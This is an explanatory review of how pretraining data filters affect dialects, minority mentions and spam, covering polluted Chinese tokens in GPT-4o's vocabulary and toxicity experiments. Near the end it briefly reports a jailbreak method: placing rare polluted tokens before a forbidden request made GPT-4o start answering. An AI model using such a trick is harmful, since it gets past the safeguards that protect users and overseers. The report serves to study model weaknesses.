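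Earlier rules may also have removed dialect text that isn't included in the 50 billion tokens. One rule requires at least 70% of a document's characters to be Arabic, which excludes dialect written in Latin letters. The stop-word rule could also remove dialect if its list contains mainly formal words, because it would then miss the Egyptian words for "now" and "want" in the example above.

The Jais 2 developers instead added 17 dialect variants to their Arabic data. No published test isolates what the dialects contributed.

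Developers can also exclude dialects unintentionally. FineWeb2's language identifier labels Standard Arabic separately from dialects such as Moroccan Arabic, so anyone who downloads only the Standard Arabic part leaves out the dialects. Adding the Moroccan part would help little, because very few of its pages are actually in Moroccan Arabic.

### Cantonese, Chinese scripts and European dialects

Written Chinese varies by dialect and, separately, by script. Cantonese speakers usually write formal texts in standard written Chinese, which is based on Mandarin, but many use Cantonese words and grammar in messages and on forums. Hong Kong and Taiwan use traditional characters, while mainland China uses simplified ones. The table shows "My bicycle is broken, can you fix it?" in three forms.

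| Form | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Standard Chinese, simplified characters | 我的自行车坏了,你会修吗? |
| Standard Chinese, traditional characters | 我的自行車壞了,你會修嗎? |
| Cantonese, traditional characters | 我架單車壞咗,你識唔識整? |

The first two sentences have the same words in different characters. Some developers might convert one script into the other so that a model does not have to learn both. This preserves nearly all the content but loses some distinctions. For example, simplified Chinese uses 发 for both 發 ("send out") and 髮 ("hair"), so a program that converts the text back has to choose from context.

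The third sentence would still be Cantonese after conversion, since it would contain 咗, which marks a completed action, and 唔, which means "not". A stop-word list or quality classifier based on standard Chinese could penalize the page for such words. If the identifier labels the page as Cantonese instead, a developer who takes only Mandarin pages will exclude it.

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how often any of this happens. The Chinese audit in an earlier section counted the spam that remains in corpora, but nobody has counted the Cantonese or traditional-script text that filters remove. Such a count would need Cantonese readers, because a page can switch in and out of Cantonese within a paragraph.

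The closest evidence for European dialects is FineWeb2's check of Bavarian, in which the word-list filter kept 98% of the pages that native speakers had confirmed as Bavarian. For Moroccan Arabic, the same filter kept 89%. These rates measure how much good text the filter keeps, which few other studies report. But they cover only one step and only pages that already had the right label, so they omit any Bavarian pages that the language identifier had labelled as German.

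### What benchmarks show about dialect

Developers can reply that they want a better model, and that the standard variety or a stricter filter raises its scores. Boukhalfa and colleagues have some evidence for this. Of the 3.51 points their cleaning added to the benchmark average, 2.86 came after the first two rounds of rules.

That evidence does not show that dialect text is harmful. The 2.86-point gain came from three changes made together: removing dialect, scoring for quality and safety, and deduplication. Any one of them could account for most of it. Three-quarters of the total improvement over raw text also came from a single benchmark, AlGhafa.

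The contents of the benchmarks matter even more. The four tests consist largely of exam questions, other multiple-choice questions and safety questions. The team says it chose standard Arabic partly because its benchmarks emphasise formal Arabic. A model that lost all its knowledge of Egyptian Arabic could still get the same score on a test that doesn't include the dialect.

English has a similar problem. Deas and colleagues note that MMLU draws on academic exams and that HellaSwag, a test of common sense, draws partly on video captions. They expect neither to contain much African American Language (AAL). Developers who choose a filter by its effect on such tests therefore do not measure its effect on dialect.

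A company that wants a model for official letters may reasonably prefer standard Arabic. Boukhalfa and colleagues state their purpose and warn users not to assume that the model handles dialects well. Removing dialects is harder to defend for a general chatbot, because many users would write to it in those dialects.

A direct test would train two models on the same number of tokens, one on standard Arabic alone and the other on a mix with, say, 15% dialect, and score both on formal and dialect questions. If the second model scored only slightly lower on the formal questions and much higher on the dialect questions, the case for removing dialect would be weak. Boukhalfa and colleagues plan to study such mixtures.

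### School newspapers and the GPT-3 filter

Testing whether filters treat authors unequally requires knowing who wrote each page, which web crawls rarely record. Dodge and colleagues considered inferring authors' identities from their writing infeasible and ethically questionable, so they measured dialect instead.

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) studied quality filtering using articles from US high school newspapers. Each newspaper has a known location, so they could compare its articles with public data about the area. They rebuilt the quality filter that OpenAI had described for GPT-3, using Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit as good examples and ordinary Common Crawl pages as bad ones. They then used it to score 910,000 articles from 1,410 schools.

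Articles from urban, educated and wealthy areas and from larger schools scored higher. The main analysis covered 968 schools and estimated the effect of each factor with the others held constant. Each effect is small, but they add up. In this invented comparison of two public schools, each row applies the study's estimate for one factor.

| | School A | School B | B's advantage in points |
|---|---|---|---|
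| Rural share of the county's population | 80% | 0% | 5.5 |
| Adults with a college degree | 20% | 60% | 2.4 |
| Median home value | $150,000 | $600,000 | 2.0 |
| Students | 400 | 1,600 | 1.2 |
| Total | | | 11.1 |

Subject matter has a larger effect on the filter's estimated probability that an article is high quality. Opinion pieces entirely about Donald Trump and the 2016 election scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by about 5 points.

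The study did not have readers grade the school articles, so it cannot rule out that schools with more resources produce better journalism. But the filter's scores were a poor measure of quality elsewhere. They did not distinguish reliable news outlets from unreliable ones, and they correlated only weakly with examiners' marks for essays in an English test.

The study compares places rather than individual authors, and a wealthy area can have poor students. The location data and other school characteristics in the main analysis explained only 14% of the variation between schools. That analysis did not include race, so it cannot show whether the filter treats Black and white students' articles differently.

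### Websites that describe their authors

For *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) found 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, where owners describe themselves. They extracted each owner's interests, occupation and location from that page, and paired the page with a random one from the same site. They then ran ten quality and English-language filters on the random pages. This study and the one on school newspapers were early attempts to link filters to the people who wrote the text.

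Gopher's rules removed 31% of pages from sites linked to Eastern Asia and 26% of those linked to Northern Europe. Gaps between subjects were much larger. The same rules removed 47% of pages from sites about women's fashion and 19% from sites about law. A classifier built like GPT-3's filter put a third of home inspectors' pages in the bottom tenth of scores and 38% of news correspondents' pages in the top tenth.

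Location mattered more for language identification. CLD2, which The Pile used to select English, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page linked to Eastern Asia as one linked to Northern Europe. This was partly because 29% of the Eastern Asian sites were about equipment and manufacturing, and such pages tend to score poorly everywhere. But Asian pages still had the lowest English scores of any continent after the team controlled for subject and length.

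Lucy and colleagues found that some paragraphs the identifiers had not recognised as English were in English but full of product names, personal names or places outside English-speaking countries. Others were in another language, often because the page repeated its content in translation. If a Chinese bicycle maker's page has an English description above a Chinese one, a filter could remove both, since most pipelines give the whole page a single label. Labelling each paragraph separately would keep the English one.

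Some expected biases did not appear. Almost all the filters gave higher scores to individuals' pages than to organisations' pages, although the team had expected the opposite because organisations can afford editors. Pages from richer countries did not score significantly higher than those from poorer ones.

The study probably understates the problem for unusual varieties of English, because it included only pages that scored above 0.5 on an English identifier. Lucy and colleagues also chose not to measure race or gender, since few people state them on such pages. Neither study of authors therefore directly tests whether filters remove more text by ethnic minorities.

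### Mentions of women and gay people

Counting mentions is easier because the evidence is in the text. Dodge and colleagues searched C4 for 22 sets of terms for gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. To see which went together with removal, they used pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI = ln(share of pages with the term that the word list removes / share of all pages that it removes)

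If the list removes 8% of all pages and 24% of those that mention a group, the pointwise mutual information (PMI) is ln 3, or about 1.1. A PMI of 0 would mean that mentioning the group makes no difference to whether a page is removed. Words for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual", had the highest values, above those for racial and ethnic groups.

Some of this removal was intended, because pornographic pages use the same words. The team read samples of 50 removed pages and judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be neither offensive nor sexual. Several of these discussed same-sex marriage or relationships. Most of the sampled pages were therefore the kind the word list was meant to remove, but the list also removed a substantial amount of ordinary writing about gay people.

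The team sorted 100,000 pages that the list had removed into groups by subject. Groups that were largely sexual accounted for only 31% of the pages. Other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics.

Stranisci and Hardmeier found that the same word list removes more mentions of women than of men. They also tested two quality classifiers, which removed far more text and removed more mentions of men than of women.

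| Filter | Western men | Western women | Men of post-colonial origin | Women of post-colonial origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Quality, based on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Quality, based on pages popular on Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

"Post-colonial" here covers people born in formerly colonised countries and some minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. Women made up 21.5% of the mentions before filtering. By these figures, the word list would lower their share to 21.2%, while the second quality classifier would raise it to 24.7%. A pipeline that used both the word list and a classifier like the second one could therefore increase women's share of the mentions.

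Filtering can change which women appear in the training data even when overall counts don't show it. Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among Western women in the removed sentences, but it was not among the five most common before filtering. A developer may want to remove such sentences. The count covers only people whom the program could match to Wikidata, an open database that contains more men than women and more Westerners than non-Westerners.

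### The 2026 audit of filters and guardrails

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (June 2026), Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues reported much larger differences. They tested four pretraining filters and three guardrails (models that check prompts and answers after a chatbot's release) on English sentences from Common Crawl that mentioned a gender or a place of origin. They concluded that these systems disproportionately flag mentions of transgender people, women and Central Americans.

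The table gives the percentage of each group's sentences that each pretraining filter flagged. The first row is for C4's word list, and Hatebase is a list of slurs. The last row sums the four rates.

| Filter | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women | Central America |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 | 99.3 |
| Dolma's classifier | 23.0 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 25.5 | 8.1 |
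| Hatebase | 5.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.2 |
| HateBERT | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Sum | 77.3 | 100.9 | 76.9 | 93.1 | 108.0 |

Only the word list showed a large gap between groups in the expected direction. Dolma's classifier and Hatebase flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones. The results for guardrails, which are not used to select training data, were closer to the word list's. For example, Llama Guard flagged 38.1% of transgender mentions and 21.5% of cisgender ones.

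The group rates are also much too high to describe web text in general, because Stranisci and colleagues calculated them on sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged. On the same Common Crawl snapshot, the same word list flagged no more than 4.2% of mentions in any of Stranisci and Hardmeier's four groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| All sentences | 10,000 | 10,000 |
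| Flagged by the word list | 100 | 100 |
| Flagged only by a classifier | 300 | 25 |
| Flagged by either | 400 | 125 |
| Word list's rate among flagged sentences | 25% | 80% |
| Word list's rate among all sentences | 1% | 1% |

The word list treats the two groups identically, yet it accounts for more than three times as large a share of flagged sentences for B as for A. The two filters together remove over three times as many sentences from A as from B. A filter's share of flagged sentences shows how much of the flagging it did, not how likely a group's mentions are to be removed.

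The published figures also do not quite match the team's description of the sample. If every sentence had been flagged by at least one of the four filters, the rates in each column would add up to at least 100%. For men they add up to 76.9%, so at least 23% of those sentences were not flagged by any filter at the thresholds used for the table. The team may have used different thresholds to select the sentences. The proportion of unflagged sentences seems to vary between groups, which makes comparisons between them even harder to interpret.

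The result for women is still credible because Stranisci and Hardmeier found a gap in the same direction when they counted all mentions. No such count exists for transgender people. The word list may well remove more mentions of them, since some of its sexual terms also appear in discussions of gender, but this audit cannot show how large the difference is.

The Central American figure needs a different explanation. The team reports only that each region had at least 50 sentences, but a rate of 0.2% requires about 400 or more, so a tiny sample is not the problem. The word list flagged nearly every sentence while the slur list flagged almost none, which is more suspicious because ordinary writing about a region would be more varied.

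Repeated advertisements could produce this pattern. The United Nations classification the team used places Mexico in Central America, and pornographic sites often list videos or performers by nationality. A few sites repeating one such list across many pages could account for most of the sentences. The sample contained advertisements for sexual services, and the team does not mention removing duplicates. The confidence intervals for the group rates treat each sentence as independent, so 400 copies of one advertisement would count as 400 independent observations. Counting the websites the sentences came from would be a quick test of this explanation.

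Stranisci and colleagues also asked two linguistics students to judge 500 sentences. The students would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged. The team had deliberately included many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed, so this figure is not an estimate of how often filters are wrong in general. Two readers are too few to represent how different communities would judge the text.

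The readers decided whether to remove a sentence by weighing the possible harms of keeping and removing it, not by judging whether it was good training text. For example, they judged an advertisement for call girls in Hyderabad worth keeping because one reader thought that sex workers might feel unrepresented without it, though a spam filter would have good reason to remove it.

### The pages that FineWeb2 removed

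Most audits have to reconstruct a filter and rerun it, because developers rarely keep the text they discard. But Penedo and colleagues publish the pages that FineWeb2's filters removed, sorted by language. Nobody seems to have published an audit of these pages for dialects or for text by or about minorities. They would be a good place to look for discarded Cantonese or Egyptian Arabic, which would extend the evidence well beyond English.

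Such an audit could be fairly small. Suppose the filters removed a million pages in some language, and native speakers found 50 good ones in a random sample of 500. The filters would then have removed an estimated 100,000 good pages, with a 95% confidence interval of about 74,000 to 126,000. If a similar sample of the kept pages gave an estimate of 800,000 good ones, the filters would have removed about 11% of the language's good pages.

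Readers could also note each page's dialect and which groups it mentions. The audit would then measure the share of good pages lost in each dialect and about each group, though rare dialects would need larger samples. Authors would still be hard to identify, except on sites that describe them.

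## What surviving spam does to language models

Filters also mistakenly keep some spam, and some of it leaves traces in finished models. These traces are easiest to find in tokenizer vocabularies, which companies often publish even when they keep their training text secret.

### GPT-4o's longest Chinese tokens

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 with a new tokenizer that was meant to handle languages other than English more efficiently. The next day Tianle Cai, a PhD student at Princeton, listed the tokenizer's 100 longest Chinese tokens. MIT Technology Review's *GPT-4o's Chinese token-training data is polluted by spam and porn websites* (2024) reports that only three were common enough for everyday conversation. Nearly all the others came from pornography or gambling, and the longest means "free Japanese porn video to watch". The longest Chinese tokens in the older GPT-4's tokenizer were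 ordinary terms such as "life cycles".

A list of the longest tokens exaggerates how much of the training text was spam because spammers repeat themselves a lot and use longer phrases, as a reader of Language Log's *OpenAI's Chinese problem* (2024) pointed out in a comment. The post itself wrongly stated that such phrases made up 90% of the language used to train the model. That claim was based on a count of the 100 longest tokens, more than 90 of which came from spam sites, but this count doesn't measure how much of the text was spam.

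### Polluted tokens in other vocabularies

Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined the Chinese tokens in GPT-4o's vocabulary by hand and used a fine-tuned language model to label those in other developers' vocabularies. Of the 773 polluted tokens they found in GPT-4o, 459 were for gambling, 219 for adult content, 47 for video and 14 for gaming, and 34 were anomalous. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

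| Vocabulary | Polluted tokens | Share of long Chinese tokens | Long Chinese tokens, approximate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 773 | 46.6% | 1,660 |
| Llama 3 | 6 | 5.77% | 100 |
| BLOOM | 118 | 1.68% | 7,000 |
| Qwen2 to Qwen3 | 48 | 1.00% | 4,800 |
| GLM4 | 19 | 0.25% | 7,600 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17 | 0.17% | 10,000 |
| Gemma 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.08% | 1,250 |
| GPT-4 | 0 | 0% | – |

Some of the tokens counted as polluted in other models are harmless. GLM4's adult tokens include "sex life" and "sexual disease", and more than half of Qwen's polluted tokens are about games, so stricter labels would widen the gap between GPT-4o and the Chinese models.

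The gap is still poor evidence that the Chinese companies trained on cleaner text. Qwen's developers started from GPT-4's vocabulary and added commonly used Chinese characters and words. A spam slogan could be frequent in Qwen's training text but missing from a vocabulary built this way.

Zhang and colleagues state that "more than 23%" of GPT-4o's long Chinese tokens are pornography or gambling in the abstract of the version published in November 2025, and "more than 40%" in the abstract of the current version. Both versions contain the same table with 773 tokens and 46.6%.

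The two figures most likely differ because they use different denominators. Adult and gambling tokens together number 678, which is 40.9% of about 1,660 long tokens. The 23% matches a different count in the appendix, where 912 of 3,920 labelled tokens (23.3%) are polluted. That set seems to include two-character tokens, since the team's labelling page lists 2,618 of them. It also counts all five kinds of pollution, and pornography and gambling alone would be 20.4%. The higher figure therefore fits the abstract's description better. The counts still do not fully agree, because the same labelling page lists only 923 tokens of three or more characters.

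### Repeating and explaining polluted tokens

Zhang and colleagues gave models one token at a time and asked them to explain or repeat it. The language model DeepSeek-V3 judged the explanations, and a repetition counted as correct only if it matched the token exactly. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Explains normal tokens | Explains polluted tokens | Repeats normal tokens | Repeats polluted tokens |
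|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.1 | 72.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-4o | 88.0 | 43.7 | 96.0 | 54.2 |
| GPT-4.5 preview | 81.8 | 47.9 | 97.1 | 60.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.2 | 46.2 | 96.7 | 51.7 |
| o3-mini | 89.0 | 30.7 | 89.6 | 33.1 |
| o4-mini | 91.4 | 39.7 | 92.6 | 36.8 |

GPT-4-turbo has the older vocabulary, in which none of these phrases is a single token, so it serves as a rough control. It repeated every phrase but explained the polluted ones 14 points less often than the normal ones. Some of the phrases are evidently hard to explain however a tokenizer splits them. One of the anomalous tokens means "leave something for the master", and it is unclear what would count as a correct explanation. So perhaps 14 points of GPT-4o's 44-point drop in explanations come from the phrases themselves. The repetition test avoids this problem because copying a phrase does not require understanding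 it.

A model can fail at copying because it receives each token as a **vector**, a list of numbers, and not as a string of characters. Training adjusts a token's vector when the token occurs in the training text. If the token rarely occurs, its vector stays close to its arbitrary starting point and carries little information about which characters the token contains. Researchers call such tokens **under-trained**. GPT-4-turbo's tokenizer splits the same slogan into short, common tokens with well-trained vectors, which the model can copy one by one.

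Zhang and colleagues suggest that the polluted tokens appeared in GPT-4o's pretraining data but not in the data used later to train it to follow instructions and hold conversations, where lottery slogans would be rare. They also report that a model given one polluted token tends to respond with others, and they think it learned this from pages where such tokens occur together, like the mC4 news page that names one lottery game 67 times.

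### From token number to frequency

The same study uses the vocabulary to estimate how common a phrase was in OpenAI's text. BPE adds frequent tokens first, so a low token number suggests a high frequency. Zhang and colleagues trained tokenizers on open corpora, counted every token and fitted the relationship

*F* = e^*a* · *i*^*b*

where *F* is the frequency of the token with number *i*, and *b* is negative. Taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line. If *b* were −1, token 100,000 would be twice as frequent as token 200,000.

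Real tokens scatter widely around such a line, so the team fitted three lines by **quantile regression**, which can penalize points above and below a line differently. For the upper line, the penalty for a point above is 999 times the penalty for a point equally far below, which pushes the line up until about 99.9% of the points are under it. The second line has about 1% of the points under it, and the third, the median line, has half.

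The team checked the lines by fitting them on one corpus and applying them to another. In three of the four corpora tested, at least 96% of the polluted tokens had frequencies between the outer lines, but in Dolma only 60% to 69% did. Even the high percentages are weak evidence that the estimates are precise, because the outer lines are drawn to contain about 99% of tokens. The estimates come from the median line, which overestimated the pollution in mC4 by almost half.

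The team then applied the method to the name of a Japanese adult film performer, which is a single token in GPT-4o's vocabulary:

1. The name has token number 185,946. The median line converts this to 0.000085% of the Chinese text.
2. The team collected Common Crawl pages containing the name and measured how much of their text it makes up. The published result implies a share of about 0.017%.
3. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.5%, the estimated share of Chinese training pages related to the performer.

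The second step affects the answer as much as the first. If the name were twice as frequent on the pages OpenAI collected as in the team's sample, the answer would be 0.25%.

As a check, Zhang and colleagues mixed such pages into The Pile, an open corpus, at a ratio of 0.5% and trained a new tokenizer. It assigned the name number 181,497, close to the real one, and three fragments of the name also got numbers close to their real ones. Ratios clearly above or below 0.5% gave different numbers.

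The Pile is mostly English, however, so the 0.5% in this experiment is a share of *all* text, while the formula estimates a share of the *Chinese* text. If Chinese made up 5% of OpenAI's text, 0.5% of the total would be 10% of the Chinese part. The two results therefore support each other less than the matching percentages suggest, and the estimate could be wrong by a large factor.

The study also reports that the name appears about 2.6 times as often as 您好, a polite "hello". Most of that ratio probably reflects length, because the formula weights each token by its size in bytes, and a five-character name is 2.5 times as large as a two-character greeting. The token numbers differ by only 1.4%, so the estimated counts should be almost equal. A performer's name being about as common as a greeting is still odd.

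### Whether the tokenizer and the model had the same data

A token's number depends only on the text used to build the tokenizer, so the 0.5% estimate applies to GPT-4o's training text only if OpenAI trained the model on similar text. There is good reason to doubt that it did. Sander Land, an engineer at the AI company Cohere, told MIT Technology Review that developers usually build the tokenizer early, then keep removing spam from the model's data for months. Tokens that were common in the tokenizer's text can then be rare in the model's. Land thinks this happened with "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username that had its own token and made earlier OpenAI models produce strange answers.

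The repetition test fits Land's explanation well. If GPT-4o's Chinese training text came to 100 billion tokens, the performer's name would have occurred tens of thousands of times at the estimated frequency, which should be plenty for a model to learn to copy it. Yet GPT-4o failed to copy nearly half of the polluted tokens. Either later training damaged what it had learned, as Zhang and colleagues propose, or the model's data had much less spam than the tokenizer's.

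A model could answer one polluted token with another even if it has never read a gambling page, so this behavior doesn't show whether the model was trained on such pages. During training, a model raises the score of the token that comes next and lowers the scores of all the others. Tokens that never come next are pushed in much the same direction, so they can end up with similar output vectors. A model that wrongly produces one of them could then easily produce another.

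Asking GPT-4o to continue spam written in common short tokens would help show how much spam it was trained on. A model trained on many gambling pages should continue them fluently, whatever happened to the long tokens, and a model trained on filtered text should do worse. For now, the vocabulary is good evidence that OpenAI built its tokenizer on text with a lot of Chinese spam, but weak evidence of how much spam GPT-4o learned from.

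OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, released in August 2025, allows a more direct check. Zhang and colleagues list it among the models with GPT-4o's vocabulary. According to a Hugging Face forum thread, *Doesn't gpt-oss use tiktoken?*, its tokenizer has 201,088 tokens, each corresponding to one row in the model's table of vectors. Anyone can download that table and compare the rows for spam phrases with the rows for tokens certainly never used in training. If a spam token's row looks just like the unused ones, the token was probably absent from the training text. A clearly different row would mean gpt-oss was trained on the phrase at least sometimes.

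Researchers can use this kind of analysis to infer which phrases appeared in gpt-oss's training data, but they can only roughly estimate how often. The analysis also cannot establish what GPT-4o's training data contained, because OpenAI may have filtered the two models' data differently.

### The vocabulary of OpenAI's newer models

OpenAI has kept the polluted vocabulary for several generations of models. Zhang and colleagues list o1, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 as using it. Replacing a vocabulary takes a lot of training, because the model has to learn a vector for every new token.

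GPT-6 probably uses the same tokenizer. Willison (2026), who maintains a program for counting tokens, wrote in October that OpenAI had not confirmed which one GPT-6 uses. But another programmer, William Liu, found that seven models, including GPT-5.5 and three versions of GPT-6, gave identical token counts on 31 test texts, with a total of 44,794 tokens for each model.

Identical counts make an entirely new tokenizer very unlikely, but a small change, such as replacing a few hundred spam phrases, could go unnoticed if the test texts didn't contain those phrases. A quick check would be to send each model a phrase like 天天中彩票 ("win the lottery every day") and see whether it counts as one token. Liu's test also did not include GPT-6.1 or anything newer.

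### Gambling phrases in Codex output

In January 2026, users began to report Chinese gambling phrases in the output of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Ryan_Rosztoczy1 (2026) wrote on OpenAI's developer forum that the phrases had appeared in both messages and code (*Chinese gambling characters in Codex CLI message and code output?*). The reports that followed are users' own accounts, some with logs, so they cannot show how common the problem was.

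In most of the accounts, the phrases appeared when the model was trying to call a **tool**, a program it can run by writing a specially formatted request. The request came out as ordinary text with spam in it, and the tool did not run.

- A user who works mainly in Japanese posted a log from 20 February 2026. GPT-5.3-Codex had finished a normal message about software testing and then tried to look up the date, but printed the request with a lottery phrase in the middle.
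- Another user had a similar problem with GPT-5.2-Chat. In one case the model repeated the name of a tool without end until the user restarted the server, and the user had to pay for the output.
- In *5.4 API Chinese Characters shown in responses during tool calls*, a developer reports that GPT-5.4 printed lottery phrases instead of updating insurance details in a product already in use.

An account named OpenAI_Support replied in the first thread that it could "definitely see the Chinese characters". It asked whether other models did the same and later asked for the IDs of affected requests, but it did not give a cause.

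Users suggested several causes, including a security breach, polluted fine-tuning data and covert advertising. Advertising is implausible, since the phrases have no links and promote lotteries that are illegal in mainland China. The phrases are also mixed with words from Armenian, Telugu, Thai and other languages.

OpenAI's format for tool requests includes the English word "commentary", and in two of the posted outputs the model wrote an Armenian or Telugu word for "comment" near where "commentary" belonged. The lottery phrases often come directly before "json", the name of the data format. The model seems to have chosen wrong tokens at points where the format allows only a few correct ones. This looks more like a failure in producing the request, with under-trained tokens appearing in place of the correct ones, than like a memory of a gambling page.

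Blocking the correct token could cause such a failure. Suppose a model gives the correct marker a probability of 99.9%, an ordinary word 0.04% and spam tokens 0.06% in total. If the software forbids the marker, the remaining probabilities scale up to total 100%, and the chance of a spam token rises from 0.06% to 60%. This would fit a report in *Is ChatGPT hacked?*, where a user says the gambling text stopped after they removed two settings, one of which limited tool calls to zero. The user was unsure whether this was a coincidence, and OpenAI has not confirmed any such mechanism.

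A later thread, *Codex Automations leak heartbeat metadata and generate unrelated Chinese text*, describes similar text appearing after scheduled tasks. One reply attributes it to hallucination and claims that Google's Gemini and other models are also affected. If Gemini does print gambling phrases, a polluted vocabulary is unlikely to be the cause. Google's Gemma models use part of Gemini's tokenizer, and Zhang and colleagues found only one polluted token in that part, meaning "game of".

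### Effects beyond odd tokens

Polluted tokens waste space in the vocabulary. The 773 in GPT-4o take up only about 0.4% of its 200,000 entries, but they are nearly half of its long Chinese tokens. If ordinary phrases had those entries instead, the same Chinese text would need slightly fewer tokens, and users who pay by the token would save a little money. But the Language Log reader who noted how much spammers repeat themselves also pointed out that turning a spam phrase into one token reduces its impact. If the model trains on the phrase, it makes one prediction for it instead of several.

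Safety is a more serious concern. Zhengyang Geng, a PhD student at Carnegie Mellon University, told MIT Technology Review that putting these tokens before a forbidden request could make GPT-4o start to answer it. A separate safety system then blocked the text before it was complete. Geng did not publish the tests, so it is unclear how often the method worked or whether other rare tokens would have worked as well.

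There is much less evidence on whether spam makes a model worse at ordinary Chinese. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it may, but their tests focus on the polluted tokens. GPT-4o explained 88.0% of normal Chinese tokens, slightly more than GPT-4-turbo's 86.1%, so their results show no sign of wider damage. But explaining single words is easy, and GPT-4o differs from GPT-4-turbo in many other ways.

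Comparing cleaned and raw corpora does not isolate the effect of spam either, because cleaning also removes duplicates, menus and badly written text. Researchers could measure that effect by training several models with the same tokenizer and the same amount of good Chinese text, but different amounts of spam. If the tokenizer were built on clean text, none of the slogans would be a single token, so any loss of ability would have to come from the spam in the training data.

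## What filtering does to a model's behaviour and values

Filters could also affect a model through the text they remove, including which views it favours and how it treats different people. The argument has three premises:

1. Filters change the mix of voices in the training text.
2. That mix affects what a model says and favours.
3. Later tuning does not undo the effect.

Earlier sections support the first premise for some filters and groups, most clearly for C4's word list and pages in African American Language (AAL).

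The other two premises need evidence from trained models. Models from different companies differ in their training text, size, tuning and much else, so comparing them can reveal a correlation but rarely a cause. Controlled experiments, in which researchers train otherwise identical models on different text, are expensive, so most use small models.

### Toxic text and later correction

In 2021, Xu and colleagues reported that common ways of making an existing model less toxic also made it worse at handling African American Language. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre and colleagues, 2023) tested filtering in a controlled experiment. Removing toxic text from the pretraining data made models less toxic, but also worse at recognising toxicity and at most kinds of question answering.

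In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model trained on more toxic text is easier to correct afterwards. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about one billion parameters, on a fixed amount of C4 text plus varying amounts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0 to 25%, and the total training text from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained each version twice with different random seeds.

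They then tried several corrections. The simplest was a prompt asking for respectful answers. They also tried steering, which finds the direction in a model's internal activity that best separates toxic from harmless text, and pushes the activity away from the toxic side while the model writes. The other two were supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains it on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other.

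The table gives average toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, as rated by the classifier Perspective API.

| Correction | ToxiGen, no 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, no 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |
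| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |

Without correction, the model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the model trained only on C4. After each type of correction it was less toxic, though only slightly after supervised fine-tuning. When 4chan text made up more than 10% of the training data, the toxicity of the steered models rose again, but it stayed below that of the steered C4-only model.

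Strong steering also damaged the ordinary writing of the model trained on 4chan text, so the result looks better than it is. That model's perplexity on web text rose to about 25, compared with 18 for the strongly steered C4 model and 13.5 for the C4 model without steering. Weak steering is better evidence because it left the two models with almost the same perplexity (about 14), and the one trained on 4chan text still scored 20 points lower on ToxiGen.

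Li and colleagues attribute the result to overlap between the directions that represent concepts in a model. These directions overlap because a model has more concepts than internal dimensions. For unit-length directions *v* and *w*, the overlap is |*v* · *w*|, which is 0 when they are at right angles and 1 when they lie along the same line. If the directions for toxicity and medical language had an overlap of 0.8, pushing the model one unit away from toxicity would also move it 0.8 units along the medical direction. In tiny models trained on artificial sequences, the direction for a rare pattern overlapped less with others as they added more examples of the pattern.

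The evidence for this mechanism in the larger models is modest. Simple classifiers using the models' internal activity recognised toxic text only about one percentage point more accurately, on average, in the model with 25% 4chan text. The team also attacked the strongly steered models with 200 prompts designed to produce harmful answers. The attacks succeeded 46% of the time against the model without 4chan text and 38.5% of the time against the model with 10%. That is a difference of 15 attacks, which could be due to chance.

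The experiment supports keeping some toxic text if a developer will correct the model later. But 4chan posts are a poor stand-in for the pages that real filters discard, which include articles on medicine and same-sex marriage. The experiment was also mainly in English. For a language that gets little tuning, the first row of the table may be the most relevant, and in that row the extra toxic text only did harm.

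### Removing a subject instead of a tone

Rathi and Radford (2026) found in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that filtering can make a model easier to control. They filtered medical text out of FineWeb-Edu, using it as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge, and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. In some versions they dropped whole documents, and in others they replaced only the medical tokens with a placeholder.

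Removing tokens worked much better than removing documents. An unfiltered model needed about 1/7,000 of the computing power to predict medical text as well as the largest token-filtered model, and about 1/30 to match the largest document-filtered one.

The pair then trained the largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. On new health questions, the model trained without medical tokens refused about twice as often as the unfiltered model, but it did not refuse ordinary questions notably more often. The document-filtered model learned the task badly and refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

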